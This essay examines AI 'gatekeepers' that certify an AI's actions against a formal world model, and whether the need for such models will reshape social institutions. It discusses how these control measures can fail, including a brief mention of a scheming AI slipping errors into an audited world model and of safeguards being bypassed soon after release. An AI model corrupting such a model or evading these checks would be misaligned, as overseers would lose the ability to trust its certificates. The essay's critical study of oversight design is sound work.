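# Formal modelability and the scope of AI gatekeepers

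## What an AI gatekeeper is and why it needs a formal model

An AI gatekeeper is a system that allows another AI's action or policy only if a proof, or something close to one, shows that it meets a safety specification. The proof relies on a world model, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to what the AI does, so a gatekeeper can work only where someone can write such a model. Engineers can write one for a power line, but modelling a labour market or a neighbourhood well enough to support a guarantee is far harder. Some people expect this difficulty to keep gatekeepers out of social and economic life. Others expect that once guarantees are worth having, institutions will come under pressure to rearrange social and economic life until a model fits. Which outcome is more likely depends a good deal on what a gatekeeper requires of its model.

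The gatekeeper design comes mainly from two documents. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) laid out the plan for a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder sponsored by the British government. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined the wider family of methods to which gatekeepers belong. ARIA's £59 million programme (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, 2024) is the main funded attempt to build a gatekeeper, though ARIA announced a change of direction in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

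The motive for an AI gatekeeper is dissatisfaction with testing. Developers mostly judge an AI model by running it on a finite set of prompts, or by asking skilled users to provoke it into bad behaviour. Such tests can prove that there is a problem, but finding none proves little. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before its release, only for users to get round its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple wants to show that the probability of an unsafe course of events stays below a stated figure for every plausible starting condition of the environment. Because there are infinitely many such conditions, no amount of sampling can establish this, and it requires an argument about how the environment behaves.

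### World model, specification, verifier

Suppose a neural network runs a power grid. Every five minutes it reads the state of the grid and decides how much power each station and battery should supply.

The world model for this controller is a function. It takes a state of the grid (the flow on each line, the temperature of the conductors, the charge left in the batteries) together with an action, and returns what may happen next. In the formal definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give, it has the type

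m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations that the AI can receive. Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets of them, so the model returns a set of distributions, which may or may not contain just one. That detail carries a lot of weight. Engineers may have good statistics on wind, and can supply a single distribution for it. They may have no sound basis for the odds that a steelworks will fire up its furnaces tonight, and then the model can hold several distributions without choosing among them. This is Knightian uncertainty, the kind to which nobody can assign a single probability. The same device allows a model to be loose on purpose, permitting more than can really happen so long as it leaves out nothing that can.

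The safety specification takes the AI's policy and the world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, which in the simplest case is a probability of harm. The policy is the AI's rule for choosing its next action based on everything it has seen and done. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that the tolerable level should ideally come from collective deliberation, since it expresses how much risk a society accepts.

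The verifier then computes that number, or bounds it, and the policy passes if the result falls in the permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with standardised tests and automated attacks in between. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for a person to read. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. In a later version of the programme thesis, Dalrymple also accepts estimates that only converge on the right answer as computing time grows, provided the method includes an adversarial search for bad cases.

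### One specification, written out

Dalrymple offers a sample specification. In words: the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have escaped harm had the AI done nothing must be below one in ten thousand. In symbols, with the notation slightly tidied:

Pr over ω ∼ Ω [ ∃v : Harmed(v, M(AI, ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, M(nothing, ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here each ω, drawn from Ω, specifies one outcome for everything unknown, such as tomorrow's wind, tomorrow's demand and which transformer fails. M(AI, ω) is the course of events that the world model generates with the AI in charge, and M(nothing, ω) is the course it generates with the AI idle and the same ω. The rest of the formula means that at least one person v comes to harm in the first course of events but not in the second.

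The comparison is fair because both runs use the same ω. If a storm brings down a village's only line, the village loses power in both runs, so that ω does not count against the controller. An ω does count against the controller when the village loses power in only one run, for example because the controller overloaded the line on a calm evening.

The formula needs care when applied to a real grid. It counts events but ignores their size, so a blackout that hurts one person counts the same as one that hurts a million. It also doesn't specify a time period. A probability of one in ten thousand per day comes to about 3.6 per cent per year if the days are independent, which is high for a power grid.

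The baseline is a larger problem. If "do nothing" means that nobody balances supply and demand, the grid collapses in the comparison run and everybody is harmed there anyway, so the specification permits the AI to do almost anything. The baseline has to be something like "the present operators carry on as usual", which somebody also has to model. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition that partly avoids this problem, under which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level and an alternative to that event would have led to a better one. If the default is "the lights stay on", a controller that causes an avoidable blackout has done harm even if doing nothing would also have caused one. They call this definition a starting point and admit that putting it into a complex world model would be a challenge.

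### Certificates

Finding a proof that a neural network keeps a grid within bounds is hard, and the natural candidate for the job is another powerful AI. Because people may have no reason to trust that AI, it must supply a proof certificate, which is evidence that a small trusted program can check. Dalrymple takes the idea from certifying algorithms, which return each answer with enough extra information for a very simple checker to confirm it. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of such a checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. People then have to trust the checker, but they don't need to know how the AI found the proof.

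A barrier certificate, one of the kinds Dalrymple lists, shows how this can work. It is a function B of the grid's state with three properties: B is zero or less in every permitted starting state, B is above zero in every state where a line overloads, and no step the world model allows takes B from zero or less to above zero. If all three hold, the grid in the model never overloads a line, however long it runs. Finding a suitable B may take an enormous search, but checking the three properties takes far less work. Versions for systems that involve chance bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state instead of ruling it out.

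For large neural controllers, even the certificate may be too complex to write by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the programme thesis, Ammann uses the grid as her example of a case where a closed-form proof may be unattainable, and proposes training a second neural network to serve as the certificate. AI still does the search, and a small checker still makes the final check.

### When the grid departs from the model

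A certificate applies only to the grid as modeled. The real grid may behave in ways the model doesn't allow, so the design adds a runtime monitor that checks incoming measurements against the model. For example, if frequency falls faster after the loss of a wind farm than the model allows, some assumption behind the certificate is false, and the system must stop relying on the certificate.

Switching the AI off is often unsafe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling the controller of a moving car is itself dangerous, and the same is true of a power grid under load. Control passes instead to a backup controller, a more cautious policy that gives up performance for stronger guarantees in a wider range of conditions. On a grid, it might hold large reserves and, if necessary, disconnect customers in a fixed order.

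The backup also changes what the verifier has to prove. In one arrangement that Dalrymple describes, the verifier must certify before each action that the backup would still very likely be able to return the system to a safe state afterward. It does not have to prove that the main controller is safe for all time. Suppose the main controller proposes to drain the batteries completely to meet the evening peak. The verifier rejects the action because, although it may do no damage in itself, it would leave the backup with no stored energy to draw on. If certification fails or takes too long, the backup takes over at once, and the check made one step earlier has already established that it can recover. Safety then follows by induction, with the verifier checking only a short way ahead at each step.

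This is a clever way to reduce what must be proved, but it still depends on a model. The claim that the backup can recover is also a claim about a model, though one with weaker assumptions, and a monitor can detect only departures that its sensors register while there is still time to act.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for how uncertainty about the model weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, we can be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confident that a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in the real world. A grid controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. With ε at one in a million, model error alone could add nearly three in ten thousand to the daily risk. That is almost three times what the sample specification allows, so meeting a bound this tight depends more on the quality of the model than on the quality of the proof.

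### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

For some properties, engineers can place conditions on the AI alone, without a world model. One is adversarial robustness, which requires that a tiny change to an input not flip the output. Dalrymple accepts that engineers can define this property from inputs and outputs, but he denies that they can define any physical kind of safety the same way.

A gatekeeper for a power grid needs a formal model because the effect of an instruction depends on conditions the instruction doesn't include. Whether raising a power station's output by 200 megawatts melts a conductor depends on the load already on the line, the heat of the day and what the neighbouring stations do in the next minute. An engineer could set a rule that no instruction may exceed 100 megawatts, and a program could enforce it without any model of the grid. But the engineer's belief that 100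 megawatts is safe rests on a model in the engineer's head, which nobody else can inspect and no verifier can use.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, makes a related point about the Perseverance mission to Mars, where the guarantee covered the onboard software but nobody had proved anything about the physical landing. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach that quotes him, concedes that its guarantees are about a model of the world and that no model is perfect. It replies that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that this one at least states them explicitly. This seems a fair answer to rival methods, but it doesn't help determine whether a good enough model exists for a particular domain.

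Pure software comes closest to being an exception. ARIA notes that verified software needs only a simplified gatekeeper, because the world model is already implicit in the specification's logic. At the other extreme, Dalrymple and colleagues observe that one would need a very detailed world model to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and their circumstances.

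### Why people must audit the model

Although a program can check a certificate, no program can confirm that the world model's equations match the real grid. If the model omits the thermal limit of one line, the AI may produce a valid certificate for a policy that overheats and destroys that line. Dalrymple therefore treats the model as the root of trust for the whole system and requires teams of humans to audit it. So the model's language has to be readable by people as well as precise enough for a machine to reason about.

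Auditing matters more because AI systems will write much of the model. In Dalrymple's plan, they draft it under expert supervision, extract equations from scientific papers and propose changes, and people review every change as programmers review code. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* rejects full automation of this step, because a mistaken or scheming AI could then introduce errors into the model, the one component whose errors no later step will catch. Ammann expects the auditing burden to grow as machines take over the proving, since trust will then rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions.

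How strict the audit has to be is less settled than Dalrymple's "must" suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models on a scale where level 1 is a trained black-box simulator and level 2 is a machine-learned causal model that people test against known scientific models. Full audit by human experts starts at level 3, and level 4 consists of formally verified abstractions of physical law. The later text of the thesis targets levels 2 to 4, so it allows models that no expert has read in full.

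An auditor can read a model and still miss what is wrong with it. Dalrymple warns in a footnote that even a fully transparent model of crime or social outcomes can encode hard-to-notice bias in its parameters or overall structure. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They would rather have the model allow a set of possible behaviours for each person. Auditors can hope for equations that are both readable and accurate for the wires and transformers of a power grid, but they may have to sacrifice some readability or some accuracy when the outcome depends on what particular people decide to do.

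## The view that gatekeepers will stay where the science is settled

Some people who want to build gatekeepers also say where gatekeepers won't work. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann writes that the approach best suits domains of which we have "a solid scientific understanding" and which are "not dominated by chaotic dynamics". A system is chaotic when tiny differences in its starting state grow until forecasts fail, as happens with the weather a few weeks ahead. Her examples of good fits include electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development. She considers chatbots a bad fit because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety "seems intractable". The approach also suits a problem less well when the outcome depends on what individuals do, unless something like the law of large numbers evens out their actions.

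If she is right, no law would be needed to keep gatekeepers out of schooling or the labour market, because they would have nothing sound to check an action against.

A power grid is full of people too, but it meets the condition about averaging. Nobody can predict when one household will boil a kettle, but if n households choose independently and each one's demand typically varies by a fraction c of its mean, total demand varies by only c/√n of its own mean. With c = 1 and a million households, that is 0.1%, so engineers can forecast the load without knowing anything about any particular family.

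This fails when people's choices move together. If the demands of any two households have correlation ρ, the relative variation of the total is

c √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

which never falls below c√ρ, however many households there are. A correlation of just 0.01 leaves it at 10 per cent. In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because others are doing so, and adding more depositors makes the total no easier to predict. So Ammann's condition admits some human behaviour, such as electricity use on an ordinary evening, and excludes other behaviour that may look just as routine until the day it changes.

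### The criteria in the first ARIA thesis

A year earlier, Dalrymple had written a similar limit into the first version of his programme thesis, which gives seven criteria for choosing applications. Two of them are scientific. A domain should be "known in principle", meaning that its main difficulty isn't a lack of scientific consensus about substantial parts of it or trouble measuring it in enough detail. It should also be "predictable in principle", so that sensitivity to initial conditions doesn't overwhelm the forecast. He wants domains that are difficult because "there's just a lot of moving parts" or, less preferably, because the computation is very inefficient.

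A power grid meets both criteria. A labour market probably fails the first, because economists still argue over how much a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and much informal work never appears in the data.

Four of the other criteria are practical. The problem should come in sizes from almost trivial to far beyond present methods. Operators should be holding back from automation because they can't rely on it. Mastering the problem should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and there should be an existing method to compare against.

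The remaining criterion concerns bias, and Dalrymple's footnote about models of crime and social outcomes belongs to it. An application can meet this criterion with unbiased data, or with a plan to stop the model from encoding and amplifying bias in its data. The criterion therefore doesn't rule out a model of crime, though it does mean extra work.

These criteria show where Dalrymple thought it sensible to start, but they are weaker evidence for a natural limit than they first appear. He wrote them for demonstrations within the life of one programme, and says only that suitable areas "likely" fit them. A funder would pick a tractable domain for a first demonstration even if the method had no limits. Dalrymple's own candidates also include complex business processes.

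### Two hypotheses about how much to model

A gatekeeper may not need a model of everything in its domain. Dalrymple ("davidad" online) set out two hypotheses to this effect in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), an early draft of the plan that became ARIA's programme.

The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that it is feasible to train a purely descriptive world model that captures enough of the critical dynamics, accurately enough, to end the "acute risk period", the time during which advanced AI threatens a catastrophe that humanity could not undo. The hypothesis also requires that people be able to understand the whole model in the way they understand existing science.

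Much depends on what "enough" means. Kolly and Segerie write in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, that the model could leave out advanced physics and cover only quantum chemistry and the levels above it. The check would reject a plan that risked interfering with experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and it wouldn't need a finished theory of physics to do so. But they call it unclear how much of the biosphere and of human civilisation the model would have to include. The hypothesis leaves that question open, though it matters most for whether gatekeepers will stay out of social life.

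The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis concerns the specification. ("Deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions.) It holds that there are features f₁, …, fₖ, which people can understand, each of which assigns to a finite course of events τ a number that is zero or negative:

fᵢ(τ) ∈ (−∞, 0]

A feature at zero registers no violation. If every feature stays near zero, we can be reasonably confident that humanity survives, and it must be feasible to keep them all there with technology within scientific reach. The upper limit is zero because, as Dalrymple and colleagues explain, a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, which relieves the pressure to optimise further. Once every feature is at zero, the AI gains nothing by acquiring more power.

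Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's example that you can be confident music won't damage your hearing if it stays below 80 decibels, even if you understand nothing about music. *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) similarly recommends specifying the absence of catastrophe, plus perhaps a few bounded tasks such as supplying clean water, and leaving "value" unspecified.

This seems right, since ruling out deafness is much easier than defining good music. But the decibel limit works because scientists already know how sound pressure damages an ear. Nobody has a comparable threshold for the damage a hiring system does to a town, so a specification that forbids harm still relies on a settled science of that harm. Kolly and Segerie also describe Dalrymple as optimistic about prohibitions that ensure safety for a few weeks, until someone finds a better solution. They warn that relying on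 a partial solution for decades could be risky.

The 2023 list also gives another reason to leave people largely unmodelled. Dalrymple wants to penalise an AI for making the world diverge from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. By itself, that penalty would reward the AI for controlling people so that they do exactly what the model predicted. He would therefore build a high degree of Knightian uncertainty about human decisions into the model. The AI would then have no single forecast to hold people to, and the most effective way to limit the divergence would be to leave them alone. He would presumably want that uncertainty in the model even if psychologists could predict people well.

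### Boundaries around persons

A specification against harm must still define harm, preferably without modelling what each person wants. Dalrymple proposes protecting the boundary between a person and the rest of the world. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), a published exchange, he says his goal is formal injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation.

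The mathematics comes from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* lists a 2022 post in which he defines boundaries as directed Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off an inside from an outside. Let I be the state of everything inside a person, B the state of the skin and senses, and E the state of everything else. In a simple version that runs in discrete time steps, B is a blanket for the inside if

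P(Iₜ₊₁ | Iₜ, Bₜ, Eₜ) = P(Iₜ₊₁ | Iₜ, Bₜ)

In words, once you know the state of the skin and senses, knowing about the outside world doesn't help you predict what happens inside next. A blade that pierces the skin violates this equation because it acts on the organs directly. To detect the violation, a verifier needs information about where the person is and what crosses the boundary, but not about what the person likes, believes or plans.

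The idea divides harms in an odd way. Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's view that boundaries could help to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the blanket. That may be acceptable in a specification meant only to avert catastrophe. Surgery is a worse problem. As Dalrymple points out, an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop an operation even if the patient had consented to it. He would like to adopt Critch's more ambitious "boundary protocols", which would allow for consent, but does not see how to fill in the mathematical details. He also calls the formalism's present treatment of time, a single global clock that ticks in steps, "clearly inadequate".

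Consent brings back much of what boundaries were supposed to leave out. Whether a patient agreed to surgery depends on what the surgeon told her, what she understood and whether anyone pressured her. Auditors could replace all that with a signature on a form, which a machine can check, but the specification would then ensure only that the form was signed. One commenter, in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, argues that any finite set of prohibitions would fail to ensure humanity's survival, and that following one such as "don't interfere with others' boundaries" could lead to a dystopia. A machine that followed that prohibition literally might, for example, prevent all surgery.

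Speech is harder still, because words reach a person through the ears, which are part of the boundary, so a lie and a warning come in by the same route. In the discussion below the 2023 list, one reader names AI-driven propaganda that leaves everyone "effectively insane" as a catastrophe that seems especially hard to specify. The respondent answers that the AI would hand over only a controller and a proof, with no normative arguments attached, and that a model agnostic about human behaviour steers the search away from policies that propagandise. But the respondent also concedes that someone could remove this provision and build a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. This part of the limit is therefore a design decision that another builder could make differently.

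If boundaries worked perfectly, they would let gatekeepers operate well beyond narrow technical domains, because a specification that needs no model of preferences can apply wherever there are people. According to *boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality*, Dalrymple proposed a "night watchman" AI in 2022 that would secure a baseline of safety for all its citizens and do nothing else. Such a system would govern a large part of social life with little information about anyone's wishes.

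### The argument and its weakest premise

The case for a natural limit can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A gatekeeper gives a useful guarantee only if its world model leaves out nothing that can happen and is still tight enough to let useful actions through.

2. People can build such models only where the science is settled, chaos doesn't dominate and individual choices average out.

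3. Institutions will run gatekeepers only where the guarantee is useful.

Conclusion: gatekeepers will stay out of most of social and economic life.

Premise 1 follows from the design and is hard to dispute. Critics dispute Premise 2 from both directions. Sceptics such as Andrew Dickson doubt that anyone can build good enough models even of physical systems, while proponents of boundaries hope that a very thin model of people could be enough.

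Dalrymple and colleagues don't treat premise 2 as a reason to avoid applications that involve people. They accept that when an AI interacts with human users or the world economy, engineers may be unable to write an accurate enough model by hand, and say the model must then come from machine learning or some other automatic method. They also allow one system to combine strong models of its engineering with weaker models of its social surroundings. Their worked examples include household robots and an agent that gives medical advice. Where the science is unsettled, they advise using a weaker model and including the extra uncertainty in the guarantee.

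Premise 2 could also be true of every application without much limiting what gatekeepers cover in total. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes this. Ammann writes that each application may be narrow, but a workflow that produces many of them across many contexts could still achieve wide and fairly general reach. Separate gatekeepers for each warehouse, port and delivery fleet would together control much of a country's trade, though none of their models would describe an economy.

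One commenter on the reply asks what fraction of economically valuable work the method could cover, and nobody in the discussion gives a number. In the first ARIA thesis, Dalrymple sets a related target of interim economic returns above 5 per cent of what unconstrained AI could yield. This is a target rather than a forecast, and a method confined to a few industries could meet it about as well as one spread thinly across many.

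Another commenter, who attended the workshop where the Guaranteed Safe AI paper was drafted, complains that advocates talk about well-understood closed domains when they argue for feasibility, but about the urgent need for guarantees on current or near-future AI when they argue for importance. The complaint is fair, though the commenter grants that the two arguments often come from different advocates. It also bears on the natural limit, because the more people believe the argument from importance, the less content they will be with a gatekeeper that works only for warehouses.

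Premise 3 is the weakest. It assumes that nobody will run a gatekeeper where no good model exists. A guarantee is sound only where there is a good model, but an institution can run a gatekeeper without one. Suppose a city wants an AI to allocate its social housing, and requires a certificate that the AI's decisions keep the yearly probability of a sharp rise in homelessness below 1 per cent. Nobody has a sound and useful model of how families and landlords will respond.

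The city might decide to do without a gatekeeper, which would confirm the natural limit on gatekeepers. But it may still deploy the AI, relying on ordinary testing instead of a proof.

Or the city might install a gatekeeper whose model allows for every response that families and landlords could make. Some of those responses lead to a sharp rise in homelessness under almost any allocation, so the verifier can't prove a bound below 1 per cent and the gatekeeper blocks nearly everything. Ammann describes a milder case in biology, where a screen that rejects every viral protein that can enter a human cell would also reject some helpful gene therapies. Biologists might accept that loss, but a housing office that can house almost no one will soon switch the gatekeeper off, loosen the model, or change the housing rules until a model fits them.

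Finally, the city might fit a model to records of past tenancies, declare it sound and run the gate on it. The AI supplies a valid certificate, the checker accepts it, and families move in. If landlords then react in a way the old records don't contain, the guarantee was worthless from the start. Unlike leaving the gate out or letting it refuse almost every allocation, this option puts a working gatekeeper in a social setting where the science isn't settled.

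davidad has an answer to worries of this kind. If any of his hypotheses fails, he expects the failure to show before deployment, which would make the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". The discussion below *A list of core AI safety problems* supplies the mechanism: if the bounds are too loose to justify confidence in a policy, the policy never leaves the box. This is a good answer for a model that allows too much. It doesn't work for a model that allows too little. In the simplest case, the verifier reports the highest probability of harm over all the possibilities m in the model M:

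bound(M) = max over m ∈ M of Prₘ(harm)

If a second model M′ contains only some of the possibilities in M, then bound(M′) ≤ bound(M). Suppose a housing model that reflects the real uncertainty allows for landlords withdrawing anywhere from 1 to 30 per cent of their flats, and its worst case gives a 20 per cent chance of a sharp rise in homelessness. If every possibility above 3 per cent is deleted, the bound might drop below 1 per cent, and the policy would then pass even though nothing about the AI or the city has changed.

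Leaving possibilities out of the model can therefore never make a policy harder to certify, and often makes it easier. An institution that needs a certificate has a motive to prefer the smaller model, and its staff may act on that motive without noticing. The check on this is the judgement of the human auditors, backed up by the runtime monitor.

Engineers already use models that lack a proof of soundness, sometimes for good reasons. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the engineers represented with three extra springs. This abstraction has no certified error bound, but it was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. She adds that a runtime monitor and a backup controller could compensate for its errors.

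This arrangement makes sense for table tennis, because the ball comes back within moments and a bad model loses a point. A bad housing model may take years to show its effects, and some effects, such as a carer now living an hour from the parent she looks after, may never appear in any data the monitor receives.

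## The view that the demand for guarantees will reshape social life to fit the model

If a housing office's gatekeeper blocks nearly every allocation, the office can solve the problem without dishonesty by changing how the housing works. Suppose the city admits only landlords who sign ten-year leases. These landlords cannot withdraw a flat this year, so a model that leaves out withdrawals is now sound. The verifier passes the policy, and the auditors have no reason to object to the model.

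The argument for a natural limit rests on the assumption that a domain's fitness for modelling is fixed. The political scientist James C. Scott wrote about states that met a society they couldn't describe and rebuilt it until they could. Levy (2010), commenting on his work, observes that Scott's planners respond to a lack of information by reshaping society to make it easier to know, and that they often succeed, at least in learning what they need for administration.

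### Forests, maps and surnames

Legibility is Scott's word for the simplified, standard form that makes a society readable to a distant administrator. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he explains that he came to the idea by asking why states had always had trouble with people who move around, such as nomads and runaway serfs. He concluded that the attempts to settle them were part of a larger effort to arrange the population so that officials could tax it, conscript it and prevent rebellion.

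His model case is forestry in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. Officials feared a shortage of wood and wanted to know how much timber the crown's forests would yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking abreast through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They tagged every tree with a nail, then counted the trees of each size by subtracting the nails left over from the number they had started with. Mathematicians worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained, and foresters scaled the result up to the whole forest. The resulting tables left out the fodder, the medicinal bark, most of the animals and everyone who lived off them, but they estimated the yield of saleable wood, which was the only quantity the treasury cared about.

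The foresters then cleared the underbrush and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of trees of the same age. Forecasts improved because the new forests varied less. Scott adds that this simplification allowed forestry to become a rigorous discipline, since foresters could now hold most things constant and test the effect of fertiliser or rainfall. I think this is the most important detail for the argument about gatekeepers. Ammann and Dalrymple both recommend gatekeepers for domains where the science is settled, but in Germany the science became settled partly because people had rebuilt the forests to suit it.

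The new forests did very well for one rotation, which could last eighty years. Peasants lost their grazing, food and medicines early on, but the treasury lost nothing until after foresters replanted the conifers. The first spruces had depended on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Over two or three generations of pure spruce, production fell by 20 to 30 per cent. Foresters tried to repair the damage by putting up nest boxes for the vanished birds and raising ant colonies, which local schoolchildren tended.

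With people, the pressure often worked through law. A cadastral map shows who holds which piece of land, so that the state can tax it. Scott argues that when such a map has the force of law, it creates the system of tenure it was supposed to record. Suppose villagers share a pasture under customs that vary with the season, but the map can record only one taxable holder. Once the courts rely on the map, that holder owns the pasture.

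Surnames have a similar history. Most Europeans had no permanent surname until at least the fourteenth century. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Scott describes Florence's attempted census of 1427. A third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, so second names were most common where the administration was strongest. The census failed, largely because Tuscans understood its purpose and stalled.

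The same essay contains what may be the best precedent for a gatekeeper. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by the number of their windows and doors, which an assessor could count from outside as a measure of size. Although no official required it, peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and Scott holds that their health suffered for more than a century.

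### What the rules leave out, and what Scott allows them

Métis is Scott's term for knowledge that comes only from practical experience and is hard to write down as rules. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a commentary on Scott's book, returns throughout to the contrast between this knowledge and formal science. Scott's example is the work-to-rule strike, in which workers nearly halt production by following every rule exactly. The strike works because no rulebook contains all the improvisations that keep a factory running. A formal scheme therefore depends on informal habits that it can't create or maintain by itself, and it may fail if it suppresses them.

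Scott doesn't think simplification alone leads to catastrophe. He says that the worst cases, such as Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers, needed four conditions together:

1. an administrative ordering of society that makes it legible;
2. a "high-modernist" ideology, meaning great confidence that experts can design social life scientifically;
3. an authoritarian state willing to impose the design by force;
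4. a civil society too weak to resist.

Scott calls legibility by itself an ordinary tool of government that supports welfare and public health as well as conscription, and he denies making a blanket case against planning. His essay gives the example of a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other towns have a Durham Road too. Both names suit the locals, but someone injured on the road is better off if the ambulance dispatcher knows it as Route 77. Some of Scott's readers place more weight on the benefits of legibility. Brad DeLong, for example, argued in Cato Unbound that a state can't protect people it can't see.

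In a parliamentary democracy, gatekeepers would supply the first of Scott's conditions and perhaps encourage the second, but they wouldn't supply the other two. So his theory gives no reason to expect gatekeepers to cause a famine, but it does give some reason to expect smaller distortions, like people bricking up their windows to avoid a window tax. Having companies run the gatekeepers wouldn't help, because Scott considers large-scale capitalism just as strong a force for uniformity as the state, except that a company's simplifications have to be profitable.

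### Activities that a computer can follow

The computer scientist Philip Agre found a similar process in the routine design of office software. In *Surveillance and capture* (1994), he contrasted the familiar image of the computer as Big Brother with what he called the capture model, in which people reorganise an activity so that a computer can track it in real time. He restated the model in *Changing Places* (2001), with a library as one of his examples.

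Agre divides the process into five stages. In *analysis*, a systems analyst reduces the activity, here library lending, to basic elements such as books, patrons, checking out and returning. In *articulation*, the analyst writes a grammar that generates every permitted sequence of those actions. In *imposition*, the library turns this description of borrowing into a rule by putting a theft detector and a guard at the door, so that nobody can leave with a book without checking it out. In *instrumentation*, the library adds bar codes and scanners to record what borrowers do, and in *elaboration* it finds further uses for the records, such as giving advice and judging performance.

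Under the rule, staff may have to fill in forms, swipe cards and use an approved vocabulary, and this extra work can make them worse at their jobs. Agre describes a trade-off in which imposing more structure lets a system do more, but supplying that structure takes more resources.

Agre thinks designers who want a computer to know what people are doing have three unpalatable options. They can confine the system to physical quantities such as temperature and to activities that people already carry out through a computer. They can reorganise the activity. Or they can rely on rough signs, as when a display with a camera treats a passer-by's glance as interest in the topic on the screen. Agre accepts rough signs where mistakes do little harm. But gatekeepers are meant for cases where mistakes do serious harm, and a sound model would have to allow for every occasion on which the sign misleads,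 so they often won't be able to rely on rough signs. That leaves keeping to physical systems, roughly as Ammann advises, or reorganising what people do. The two views of gatekeepers differ mainly over which of these two options institutions will choose.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes the physical version of this reshaping. In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, uses "enveloping" for the wider practice of fitting surroundings to machines. A dishwasher has its own envelope, a closed box in which a simple mechanism can work. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his later work notes that the result is the same as washing by hand, though the process is drastically different. Floridi argued that enveloping had spread from factories into everyday life, and that driverless vehicles were moving around more easily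 because their surroundings had become better suited to them. He warned that people might have to adapt to their machines because that would be the only way to make things work.

In 2011 Floridi attributed this to the limits of AI, which he thought produced clever results without being intelligent. That explanation is less convincing now, but the need to satisfy gatekeepers provides another. A capable AI might easily handle a clinic that orders its medicines in unscripted phone calls, yet be unable to prove that it will. In that case the surroundings have to suit the verifier, however intelligent the AI is.

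### A theory that changed its market

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives the best evidence that a mathematical model can change an activity until the model fits. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) argues that financial economics altered the markets it analysed. When acting on a model changes the thing it describes, the effect is called performativity. In the strong form, which MacKenzie names "Barnesian" after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using a model makes the world more like the model. He uses "counterperformativity" for cases where using a model makes the world less like it.

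His main case is the Black–Scholes model of 1973, which puts a price on an option, a contract giving its holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. The model assumes that trading costs nothing and that people can buy shares entirely with money borrowed at the risk-free interest rate. In *An Equation and Its Worlds* (2003), MacKenzie calls such assumptions wildly unrealistic for 1973. At first, prices on the new Chicago options exchange fitted the model even less well than prices in the older New York market had. By the second half of the 1970s, the gap was too small to matter economically. One reason was that Fischer Black, who had helped devise the model, sold traders sheets of theoretical prices. Traders used them to find options that were expensive or cheap relative to each other, then sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones, which pulled prices toward the model.

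Trading costs also fell over the period, partly because of new technology and free-market politics. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) concludes that the theory succeeded because markets changed to fit its assumptions and traders used it, not because it described patterns that already existed.

MacKenzie thinks the period in which the original model was self-confirming is over. He also says that not just any formula could have become true in this way. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled every price, traders who relied on the formula would have lost money to others who spotted the error. This correction is much weaker outside finance because, for example, nobody profits from noticing that a housing model leaves out carers.

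### From a refused action to a redesigned activity

No published work seems to apply these ideas to gatekeepers or to guaranteed safe AI, though there are related arguments about software in general. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* extends Scott's account to a world that people see through data structures. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) cites him for the claim that hand-coded systems, such as those that decide eligibility for public benefits in Florida and Texas, flatten local complexities. The argument about gatekeepers below therefore combines Scott, Agre, Floridi and MacKenzie with the design that Dalrymple and colleagues describe.
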